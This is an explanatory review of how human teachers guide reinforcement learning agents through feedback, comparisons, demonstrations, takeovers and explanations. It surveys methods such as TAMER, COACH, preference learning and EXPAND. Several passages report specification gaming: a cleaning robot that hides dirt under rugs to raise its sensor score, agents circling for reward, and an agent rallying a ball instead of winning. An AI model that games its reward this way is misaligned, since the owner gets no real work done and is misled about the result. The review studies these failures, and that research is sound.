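# Teaching reinforcement learning agents human values through explanations

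## Why people guide agents during training, and what each side can explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have applied it to board games, robots, recommender systems and chatbots. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. It is meant to represent what people want from the agent, but often does so badly. One remedy is to have a person, called the teacher, watch the agent during training and judge or correct its behaviour. The teacher can also explain why a behaviour was good or bad, and the agent can show what it is doing or what goal it has inferred.

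### A cleaning robot and its reward

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) models a floor-cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and one disposal bin. The robot's state at each moment includes its position, whether it is carrying dirt, and the condition of each cell. It has six actions: moving in each of four directions, vacuuming, and laying a rug over the dirt beneath it. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, or empties the load if the robot is on the bin. The robot can carry only one unit at a time.

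An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) writes a policy π either as π(s) = a, which assigns one action to each state, or as π(a|s), which gives every action a probability in each state. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the long-run total of the rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

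Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from each action in each state. After every step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The agent learns from the gap between the estimate and this sum, called the temporal-difference error, without anyone telling it which action was correct.

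Now suppose that the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not read as dirty. Putting a rug over dirt raises this seemingly reasonable measure of cleanliness just as vacuuming does, and it saves the trip to the bin. In an example with invented distances, the robot starts on a patch of dirt three steps from the bin, next to a second patch four steps from the bin. At every step, it gets one point for each patch that no longer reads as dirty. If it covers the first patch, moves over and covers the second, it has 18 points after ten steps, though it has removed no dirt from the floor. If it vacuums the first patch, carries the dirt to the bin, comes back and vacuums the second, it has 11.

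Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, recalls two older cases in which agents received high reward for useless behaviour. One agent rode a bicycle in circles. Another, a boat, got stuck in a loop that kept giving it reward and never completed its task.

### People are already in the loop

People chose the sensor and the six actions, and Taylor builds a general argument on this. He disagrees with Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who proposed in a 2021 paper that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities that intelligence researchers care about. Taylor grants that reward can drive a great deal of behaviour, but he replies that at present the reward comes from a person. People also decide whether a problem suits reinforcement learning, define the states and actions, pick the algorithm and judge when a policy is fit to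 use. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) defend the same thesis in a long survey, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the work into four phases (development, learning, evaluation and deployment) and find that people make decisions in every one, including whether to go back a phase when the policy performs poorly.

In practice, people often design rewards by trial and error, and they can struggle even with simple problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving. The researchers behind eight of them described how they designed their reward, and all eight used roughly the same method. They wrote down a weighted sum of a few attributes, trained the agent, and adjusted the weights or attributes by hand until they were satisfied with the policy. Only one of the ten publications thoroughly described its reward function and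 the other settings that define the learning problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues in which practitioners struggled with reward design in a small test world called Hungry-Thirsty.

Taylor's argument does not show, however, that people should keep intervening while the agent learns, because an engineer who only writes a reward function is already "in the loop" in his sense. He treats human help during learning as an addition to the decisions that people cannot avoid making. He cites earlier experiments in which such help improved learning, but leaves open which kind of help suits which person and task. He also allows that agents may one day find tasks on their own. The rug example makes a better case for guidance during training, because an owner who did not think of rugs when choosing the sensor will still see that something is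 wrong as soon as they watch the robot.

### What "values" means in this research

Experiments with agents that explain themselves usually model a person's values with the same kind of weighted sum that the driving researchers tuned by hand. Someone lists a few goals, and each goal i gets a score fᵢ for how well a plan serves it. The reward is then w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where the value weight wᵢ measures how much goal i matters to the person.

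Suppose a robot has two cleaning plans. The first clears four patches of dirt and makes noise for 40 minutes, while the second clears three and makes noise for 10. An owner who gives 10 points per patch and subtracts 1 per minute of noise scores the plans at 0 and 20, and prefers the second. An owner who subtracts only 0.2 per minute scores them at 32 and 28, and prefers the first. Researchers in the field say that an agent has learned its owner's values when it has worked out these weights. The word sometimes means a preference about style or safety instead, such as keeping well away from a cot, but it rarely refers to moral views.

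This is a narrow notion of values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes human values as multiple, competing, changing over time and highly sensitive to context. Weights can represent the competition, but they can't represent an owner who minds noise only at night unless someone has made "noise at night" a separate goal. When an experimenter reports that an agent learned a person's values, the agent has usually learned the person's priorities among goals that the experimenter had already named.

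### The training loop and its two kinds of explanation

Training with a teacher repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts. The robot crosses the grid and lays a rug over some dirt.
2. The agent shows or explains something. At the least, the teacher sees the behaviour. The agent may also display the sensor count that it is raising, or highlight the cells that weighed in its choice.
3. The teacher responds. The response may be evaluative feedback (a judgement that the behaviour was good or bad), a preference comparison (a choice of the better of two stretches of behaviour) or a takeover, in which the person replaces the agent's action with their own. A reason may come with it.
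4. The agent updates its policy, or its estimate of the reward function, and acts again.

A teacher's reason is the information they add to a judgement to explain why they made it. A reason is useful because a score alone doesn't show what the teacher was responding to. If the owner gives the rug episode a −1, the problem might be the rug, the route, the corner of the room or that the robot wasn't carrying anything. The agent can tell these apart only by collecting more scores. If the owner also marks the covered cell or says that the dirt is still there, the agent can rule out most of these possibilities at once.

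An agent's explanation is information about its behaviour, its plans or the goal it has inferred. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining such agents, sorts the methods by whether they explain the whole policy, one sequence of events or one choice of action. Explanations help a teacher decide what to correct next, and sometimes show whether correction is working at all. *Grounding Insight* (2026) describes a teacher who watches an agent fail a task repeatedly and concludes that it is learning nothing. That conclusion can be false, because an agent's estimates may shift well before its behaviour improves. The paper proposes a signal, computed from the temporal-difference error, that shows the teacher when the agent has had something like an "Aha!" moment, which a running total of reward would not reveal.

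Retzlaff and colleagues recommend two-way explanation from the learning phase onwards, so that people can respond to the agent's explanations as well as read them. They concede that the interactive approach is still at an early stage.

### Origins in the teaching of classifiers

Much of the groundwork comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In interactive machine learning, people build and adjust a classifier through an interface instead of leaving this to an automatic procedure. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, name EluciDebug, a system for sorting email, as the proof of concept for the first framework to explicitly use explanations in this setting. EluciDebug showed users which words counted towards classifying an email as "work" or "personal", and by how much, and let them raise or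 lower each word's importance.

EluciDebug worked with one simple type of classifier. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, extended the idea to classifiers in general and called it explanatory interactive learning. In their method, CAIPI, the program picks an example, predicts its category and highlights the parts of the input that drove the prediction. A person then checks both. When a prediction is right for the wrong reasons, a person who supplies only labels has nothing to correct, but in CAIPI the person marks the parts that should not have counted. The program then trains on copies of the example that keep the same label but have those parts scrambled, so that they no longer help it to predict.

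One of their tests shows why labels can be insufficient. They used small coloured images that obeyed either both of two rules or neither. One rule was that all four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three middle cells of the top row had different colours. A program therefore could not learn from any number of labels which rule its teacher had in mind. Correcting the explanations pushed one type of classifier towards whichever rule the experimenters had chosen, but had little effect on a second type, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

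In another test, Teso and Kersting planted a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but is irrelevant to the task. Each clothing picture had a small patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The classifier got 48% of the test pictures right without corrections and 82% with one scrambled copy per training picture. The corrections came from simulated users who never made a mistake or missed a false cue, so the results show how much good reasons help the classifier, but not whether people can provide them.

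Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) later compared six such methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. On a similar set of clothing pictures, five of the six raised accuracy from 58.3% to between 76.7% and 89.4%. The sixth, which rewards a classifier for relying on the right regions but does not penalise it for relying on the wrong ones, left accuracy at 58.2%. None of the six improved accuracy on a set of medical skin images.

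Retzlaff and colleagues count a 2006 system by Thomaz and Breazeal among the earliest work on interactive reinforcement learning. Its trainers could direct approval or disapproval at particular objects as well as at the agent's behaviour. By 2020, Guan and colleagues were asking trainers to mark the image regions behind a good-or-bad judgement, similar to what Teso and Kersting had asked of people labelling pictures. Unlike a classifier, which learns from a fixed pool of examples, an agent has a policy that determines which situations arise, so a teacher can't praise a robot for going to the bin if it always reaches for the rug.

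### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the agent's behaviour. It is plausible if it fits what the listener expects, whether or not it is faithful. If the cleaning robot displays the message "I go where the dirt is", the owner will find this sensible, and it matches what they see. To check whether it is faithful, somebody has to interfere, for instance by making the sensor report a dirty cell as clean. If the robot now drives past that cell, the sensor reading, rather than the dirt, determined its route. Researchers use more systematic versions of this check. In one listed by Retzlaff and colleagues, they delete a single input feature and see whether the output changes as much as the explanation implied. In another, they measure how far the explanation's predictions depart from the model's.

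Unfaithful explanations are particularly harmful in teaching. Teso and colleagues point out that a fault shown in such an explanation may not exist in the model, so the teacher wastes effort on a correction that teaches the model nothing. The teacher is also unlikely to notice. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions of a simple image classifier, with the same images, predictions and labels in each. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the highlighted pixels settled on the correct corners and fell to 12% when they settled elsewhere. The sample is tiny and the same students saw all three sessions in turn. Still, the program's predictions were the same each time, so the students' beliefs changed because of the highlighting, and made-up highlighting would presumably have had the same effect.

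A further difficulty is that when an explanation technique has been used in training, a clean result from it is weak evidence that the shortcut has gone. One of the methods that Friedrich and colleagues tested penalises a classifier whenever a particular explanation technique shows it relying on the planted patch. On images of handwritten digits, reliance on the patch fell from 23.1% to zero when measured with that technique, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with a different technique on the same classifiers. Some of the remaining 32.1% may be noise in the second technique.

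Explanations cannot be perfectly faithful, according to Teso and colleagues, because people can take in only a simplified account and accurate explanations can take too long to compute while someone waits. Retzlaff and colleagues describe further obstacles for reinforcement learning agents. Early in training, a network may have no coherent behaviour to explain. Heatmaps, which researchers borrowed from image classification, show which parts of an image mattered in one state, but they do not relate those parts to the other actions open to the agent or the reward it expected from each. A heatmap of the cleaning robot's view could correctly highlight the dirt and the rug without showing the owner why the robot preferred the rug to the bin.

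## How feedback, demonstrations and takeovers change a policy

When the owner of the cleaning robot presses a "bad" button, the robot receives a number, and its designer must decide how the learning algorithm uses it. The algorithm can treat the number as a reward to collect, as a judgement to predict, or as a measure of how the last action compares with the robot's usual behaviour. Depending on this choice, the same button presses can bring the robot to the bin or keep it circling.

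### Approval as reward

Suppose the robot is three steps from the bin. The teacher gives +1 for every step towards it and nothing for a step away, and the session ends when the robot arrives. If the robot treats these points as reward, with a discount factor of 0.9, driving straight to the bin earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on, or 5.26 in total. The teacher meant to encourage progress, but the robot maximises its reward by never arriving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note that earlier researchers often ran into such "positive reward cycles" when they used human feedback as reward.

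Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by making retreats cost something. The designer gives every state s a potential φ(s), for instance minus the number of steps to the bin. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses are γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀), then γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁), and so on. Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is −φ(s₀), provided that the potential is zero where the run ends. The agent can't change this total because it can't change where it started. In the example, the straight drive and the endless circling both earn a total bonus of 3, so which one is better depends on the ordinary reward. Shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing the best policy. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement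 Learning*, credit this result to Ng and colleagues and add that it still holds when the potential changes during training.

This guarantee is useful only if the reward function is right. When the reward was the sensor count, covering dirt with rugs was the best policy, and it remains the best policy whatever potential the designer adds. An owner who objects to this has to change the goal, which requires a signal that lacks the guarantee. The teacher who gave +1 for each approach changed the goal by accident.

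Abel and colleagues place shaping in a wider family of agent-agnostic protocols. These work with any learning algorithm because the teacher alters only the states the agent sees, the rewards it receives and the actions it sends to the environment. In one protocol, action pruning, the teacher blocks bad actions. For example, when an agent in a grid with lava pits tries to step into the lava, the protocol keeps it where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or lower.

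Pruning can also preserve the best policy. Suppose the teacher's estimates of each action's long-term value are wrong by at most ε. The best action can then look at most 2ε worse than the action that looks best, so the teacher keeps it available by blocking only actions that look more than 2ε worse. Each remaining action is at most 4ε worse than the best one, though small mistakes at every step can add up to a larger loss. Because the method is designed to work with any algorithm, the agent cannot ask its teacher informative questions, and the teacher cannot fit the advice to what the agent already knows. Abel and colleagues also used programs in place of live teachers, who would have slowed training too much.

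### Approval as something to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, removed the task's reward. Their framework, TAMER, assumes that a teacher who calls an action good has already considered where it leads. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up approval over time, as Thomaz and Breazeal's 2006 agent did. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much approval each action would get in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. The teacher in the bin example then does no harm, because in every cell the robot predicts 1 for the step towards the bin and 0 for the step away, so it drives straight there.

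At each time step, the program checks for new feedback. If there is any, it compares the approval it received with the approval it predicted and adjusts its prediction to shrink the gap. If there is none, it changes nothing, because the teacher may have looked away or may already be satisfied. In fast tasks, the program must also work out which action the teacher meant. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in under 0.2 seconds, so they spread each judgement over actions taken at least 0.2 seconds earlier, according to how likely each was to be the target.

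Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the quickest comparable method without a teacher cleared about 5. Other methods eventually reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred. In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. Their agents beat a standard algorithm for the first five attempts, after which the better-tuned version of that algorithm caught up. TAMER agents needed less practice early on but reached a lower peak, as one would expect of agents that can only be as good as their teacher's judgement.

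### Approval relative to current behaviour

TAMER works best if a teacher always gives the same action the same score. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. Online participants scored every step from −50 to 50. They did not know that the experimenters had programmed the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, the dog cut through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

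People whose dog had been cutting through the green gave the first step of that round an average of +9.8. Those whose dog had already been taking the detour gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been taking the best route gave it −10.8. So whether people praised or punished the same step in the same place depended on what they had seen the dog do before.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the current policy's norm:

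A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the same quantity that Q-learning estimates, and V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the action worth 1, the action worth 2 has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent switches to the action worth 3, the action worth 2 has an advantage of about −1. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, which fits the observation that teachers give less feedback over time.

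Their algorithm, COACH, uses the teacher's feedback f directly as the advantage. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy and α for the size of each adjustment, the update is

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction in which θ must move to make the action just taken more likely. Approval moves the policy in that direction, disapproval moves it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. COACH also matches each judgement to an earlier action to allow for the teacher's reaction time. The original robot experiment used a delay of about 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep neural networks, needed just over one second for its task and teachers.

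MacGlashan and colleagues tried both algorithms on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, they used many quick rewards to teach the robot running TAMER to stay still whenever it saw a ball. When it later stayed still correctly, it got a single reward, which was less than it had predicted, so it lowered its estimate for staying and drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The comparison helps show how the algorithms work, but one of the paper's authors did all the teaching.

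They also proved that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. To give such feedback, a teacher would have to know the agent's policy exactly, but in practice teachers can only estimate it by watching. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges when teachers score actions by their advantage, by their immediate reward or by whether they match the policy being taught.

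### Labels and comparisons

Policy shaping, despite its name, has little to do with potential-based shaping. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each judgement as evidence about whether an action is the right one in that state. Their method, Advise, counts the "right" and "wrong" labels. If a teacher labels correctly with probability C, and "right" leads by Δ labels, Bayes' rule turns even odds into

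P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With a teacher who is correct 80% of the time, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give a probability of 0.94 that the action is right. The agent combines this with what it has learned from the task's reward. Griffith and colleagues report that Advise handles infrequent and inconsistent feedback well. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels still converts them into values, which they had claimed to avoid. Counting labels also creates a more practical problem in the case of MacGlashan and colleagues' dogs. If a teacher praises the detour on Monday because it improves on the green squares, that "right" label still counts on Friday, when the dog should be taking the best route.

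With preference comparisons, the teacher doesn't have to choose a score at all. Researchers usually turn the choices into a reward function with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two stretches of behaviour, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If two behaviours have estimated returns of 2 and 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the person preferring the first. Training adjusts the estimated rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the teacher keeps choosing the second behaviour, training raises its estimated return above that of the first. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. Comparisons can therefore show that one behaviour is better than another, but not whether either is good.

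DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a system, built with OpenAI, that periodically showed a person two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which came closer to the goal. A neural network learned from the answers to predict reward, and the agent trained on those predictions. People taught a simulated robot to do backflips this way, and 30 minutes of feedback was sometimes enough. They reviewed only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, though this still meant hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. The method failed completely on the games Qbert and Breakout.

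Unlike TAMER, this agent maximises its predicted reward over the long run, so the circling problem can return. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent reached situations that nobody had judged, where its reward predictions could be far too high. One agent learned to hit a ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point.

### Demonstrations

A teacher can also do the task while the agent records it. The simplest way to use the recording is imitation, where the agent learns to repeat what the teacher did in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a goal that would make the teacher's behaviour sensible, then trains a policy for that goal.

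The answer has to allow for mistakes. In the noisily rational model, people can choose any behaviour, but better behaviour is exponentially more likely. The probability of behaviour τ, with return R(τ), is

P(τ) = e^(βR(τ)) / (the sum of the same expression over all possible behaviours)

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. With only two behaviours and β = 1, this choice model is the Bradley-Terry model.

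In the earlier cleaning example, the robot chooses between a thorough, noisy plan and a quieter one that leaves more dirt. It considers it equally likely that its owner subtracts 1 point per minute of noise or only 0.2. The owner then demonstrates the quieter plan. With the scores from that example and β = 0.1, an owner who subtracts 1 point would do this with probability 0.88, and one who subtracts 0.2 would do it with probability 0.40. The robot's probability for the 1-point penalty should therefore rise from 50% to 69%. Further demonstrations would make the estimate more precise.

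Demonstrations would still leave the owner's reason unclear, because the quieter plan is also the shorter one, and an owner who wanted to save the battery could have demonstrated the same thing. The model also assumes that mistakes are random, so if a person always makes the same mistake, it will learn that mistake as a preference. Knox and Stone point out that some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, are too difficult for most people to demonstrate, though they can still judge the result.

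### Takeovers in robot learning

A takeover demonstrates an action, rejects the one the robot was about to take, and suggests that the robot's last few actions were leading to a bad outcome. HIL-SERL, a 2025 system that later researchers use as a baseline, mainly stores the corrected movements with the robot's other experience and learns from both. Three methods from 2026 use more of the information in a takeover, and also assume that the person's corrections are imperfect.

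*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. The policy moves towards the person's action and away from the robot's. The strength of this push is close to 1 in states where the robot estimates that the person's action will earn much more reward than its own current choice, one half where it estimates that they will earn the same, and close to 0 where it estimates that its own will earn much more. In one test, the operator only moved the arm out of danger, without bringing it closer to the goal. OHP-RL's success rate at moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while that of SiLRI, a rival method that relies more on imitation, fell from 66% to 30%.

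In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns the value of reasonable actions from successful human runs, and lowers its estimates for up to ten actions before each takeover. It also learns a boundary around the actions that people tend to take. Training pushes the policy back towards human behaviour only outside this boundary, so the robot can find better actions within it. When Luo and colleagues added a penalty for departing from human behaviour inside the boundary, success at threading two cables into their slots was 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty, though they ran each version only once. The boundary doesn't always help, as success on a gear assembly task rose from 95% to 100% when they removed it.

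Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start from a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and train a small policy to adjust its output. A separate model predicts how a person would correct each movement and how consistently people correct each joint. The policy must stay close to the predicted correction for joints that people correct consistently, and has more freedom for joints where their corrections vary. In the data Zhao and colleagues examined, corrections to some joints varied about three times as much as corrections to others.

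| Study | Tasks | Success without human help | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Press a bell; push a ball; move a sandbag | 100%; 70%; 68% | 100%; 46%; 66% |
| Luo and colleagues | Push a block; unscrew a cap; assemble gears; insert a plug; route two cables | 100%; 100%; 95%; 91.7%; 95% | 86.7%; 76.7%; 38.3%; 5%; 5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Plug in a phone charger; hang a snack packet; align a cloth; place a bowl (simulated) | 100%; 85%; 90%; 90% | 93.3%; 21.7%; 73.3%; 76.7% |

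Luo and colleagues' robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, which is fast for a physical robot. The comparisons between methods are less certain, because each team ran competing teams' software on its own robot and tasks. HIL-SERL never succeeded at plug insertion in Luo and colleagues' tests, but a different team trained it to insert a plug in 50 out of 50 attempts. That team's robot started each attempt from the same position with the plug already in its grip, while Luo and colleagues' robot started from varying positions and had to pick the plug up first.

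It is also unclear how far these takeovers can change the goal. In the bell task, the robot earned its reward for any successful press, and the takeovers taught it to come in from above instead of sliding in from the side. The person was choosing among behaviours that already earned the reward. If the reward itself is wrong, Mo and colleagues' method could give too little weight to the corrections that matter. Suppose the cleaning robot has learned from its sensor that laying a rug is worth 2 points more than carrying the dirt to the bin. When the owner takes over and drives to the bin, the formula would give this correction a strength of only 0.12.

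### The cost of constant supervision

Someone has to watch the robot during this training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't scale, because operators get tired, respond inconsistently and cost money for every hour of training. Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this argument. Their method needed fewer takeovers than its rival on all three physical tasks, but a person still controlled the robot for 65% of the time steps while it learned to align the cloth.

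Liu and colleagues' system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator with rules based on a single demonstration. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, a motion planner brings it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten such interventions, the system stops intervening.

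On six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer, AutoSERL succeeded 50 times out of 50. It needed less training time than HIL-SERL on three tasks, the same on two and slightly more on one. Hanging up a spoon took 35 minutes instead of 70, while inserting a USB plug took 8 minutes instead of 6. In the plug task, the robot also improved on the demonstration, finishing in 54 steps instead of 99.

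These results show that software can take over keeping a robot near a known path, but not that it can replace the teacher's judgement. A person still marked each attempt as a success or failure, recorded the demonstration and chose the recovery points. The rules used by Liu and colleagues can detect when an arm has left the path, but not when the path now leads somewhere the owner wouldn't want it to go. Every task involved one held object and one target, and the researchers concede that a single demonstration cannot prepare the robot for very varied failures.

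### The missing reason

The operator in the bell task pulled the arm back because a push from the side could tip the bell over. The robot recorded what its cameras saw, the movement it had proposed and the movement that replaced it. It can learn to approach the bell from above, but it has no record that tipping was the problem. If it later encounters a button fixed to a wall, it can't determine whether it should approach that from above too.

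Scores, labels, comparisons and demonstrations also leave out the person's reasons. In Abel and colleagues' pruning protocol, the agent doesn't even learn that a person stepped in. It stays in the same state and receives a large negative reward, as though both came from the environment.

Knox and Stone had good reason to ask so little of teachers, who sometimes know whether an agent did well or badly but not why. Often, though, teachers do know why, and could explain in a few words or by pointing to the object in the image that mattered, if the algorithm could use the explanation.

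## Reasons given by the teacher

The operator who pulled the arm away from the bell knew that the bell might tip over, but the robot could not use that knowledge. A reason can change a policy only if a designer turns it into a loss, a number that measures how wrong a program is and that training is meant to reduce. Programs usually have a loss that penalizes wrong answers. Methods that learn from reasons add a second loss that penalizes answers that depend on the wrong part of the input.

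### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this for classifiers. A person marks the parts of an example that should not affect the prediction. The program then calculates the input gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Apart from a standard penalty on large network weights, training minimises

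loss = prediction error + λ₁ · (sum of the squared gradients at the marked parts)

λ₁ sets how much the reasons count. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two terms roughly equal in size. If λ₁ is far too large, the right answers have almost no influence on training, and the network does no better than guessing.

They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture had a grey patch in a corner whose shade indicated the correct digit only in training, the same kind of shortcut as in Teso and Kersting's clothing pictures. Without reasons, the network got 99.6% of the training pictures right and 55% of the test pictures. With the patches marked, it got 96% of the test pictures right, matching the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

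A few reasons can be enough to change which rule a network learns. On coloured images with the two rules that Teso and Kersting also used, the network always learned the corner rule when trained without explanations. Marking the corners as irrelevant in 50 images (0.2% of the data) made it switch to the other rule, as long as every training batch included some marked images. Otherwise, the switch took about 1,000 marked images.

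### EXPAND

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) brought visual reasons to reinforcement learning in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, EXPAND, learns from the task's reward and from a teacher at the same time.

1. The agent attempts the task four times, learning from the reward with a form of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network.
2. The system replays a recent attempt to the teacher as a video.
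3. The teacher presses a key to call an action good or bad, and boxes the objects that mattered for the decision.
4. The system makes five copies of each judged image, with different amounts of blur outside the boxes.
5. Training adjusts the network so that it agrees with the teacher's judgements on the original and blurred images, and the agent tries again.

Each keypress and its boxes apply to every frame the teacher saw between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout.

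The judgement enters training through the advantage loss. EXPAND compares the judged action a with whichever action the agent currently rates highest:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (the highest Q-value in state s)

This is zero for the top-rated action and negative for every other. If the teacher calls a good, the loss is the gap between them:

L_good = (the highest Q-value in s) − Q(s, a)

If the teacher calls a bad, there is no loss unless a is the top-rated action. In that case,

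L_bad = Q(s, a) − (the highest Q-value among the other actions − m)

where m is a small margin, set to 0.05. Suppose the cleaning robot rates laying a rug at 2.0 and vacuuming at 1.5. A "bad" for the rug produces a loss of 2.0 − 1.45 = 0.55, and a "good" for vacuuming produces a loss of 0.5. Training shrinks both by lowering the value of the rug and raising that of vacuuming. The margin keeps up the pressure if the two values tie.

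EXPAND and COACH both use the term "advantage", but in EXPAND, unlike in COACH, "good" means that the action is right regardless of the agent's current policy. EXPAND therefore has the same problem as Advise when teachers raise their standards.

The reason enters through the blurring. A mask M has the value 1 at every pixel inside a box and 0 everywhere else. If x is the image, G(x) is a blurred copy and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, the formula printed in the paper is

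φ(x) = x ⊙ (1 − M) + G(x) ⊙ M

For a pixel inside a box, M is 1, so the first term vanishes and the blurred pixel remains. Outside the boxes, the image stays sharp. This is the reverse of what the paper's text describes. The version that matches the text is

φ(x) = x ⊙ M + G(x) ⊙ (1 − M)

The error is probably only in the printed formula, because Guan and colleagues describe a sample image in which the boxed objects stand out against blurred surroundings. They blurred the surroundings instead of blacking them out because a black patch can have its own meaning, as in one of their tasks, where a black cell marks the destination.

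EXPAND uses the blurred images in two ways. It applies the advantage loss to them, so an action that was good in the original image should also be good in the blurred one. It also adds an invariance loss, which covers all the actions, including those that the teacher did not judge:

L_I = the average of |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)| over all blurred copies fᵢ(s) and all actions a

The invariance loss is zero when blurring the background changes none of the agent's estimates. The total feedback loss is the advantage loss plus 0.1 times the invariance loss. When Guan and colleagues removed either use of the blurred images, the agent still learned faster than one trained on judgements alone, but using both worked best.

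### How well EXPAND performed

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on five tasks. One was Pixel-Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi has to find the right passenger among several and take them to the destination. The other four were Atari games: Pong, Asterix, the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and the driving game Enduro, cut to 1,000 steps.

| Comparison method | What it does with the teacher's input | Result |
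|---|---|---|
| DQN-Feedback | Uses the advantage loss without boxes | Slower than EXPAND on four tasks, level in Montezuma's Revenge |
| DQN-TAMER | Combines Q-learning with TAMER, without boxes | Worse than EXPAND on all five |
| Ex-AGIL | Trains a second network to predict the boxes and hides the rest of the image | Better than DQN-Feedback only in Pong |
| Attention-Align | Penalises the agent when its heatmap differs from the boxes | No usable policy on any task |
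| Blurring or cropping the whole image | Ignores the boxes | No gain, and sometimes a loss |

Attention-Align is the most similar of these to the methods that work for classifiers, and it received the same boxes as EXPAND. Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the boxes conflicted with pursuing reward, and that this kind of loss may not suit reinforcement learning, where training is less stable. Whether a teacher's reasons help therefore depends partly on how the algorithm uses them.

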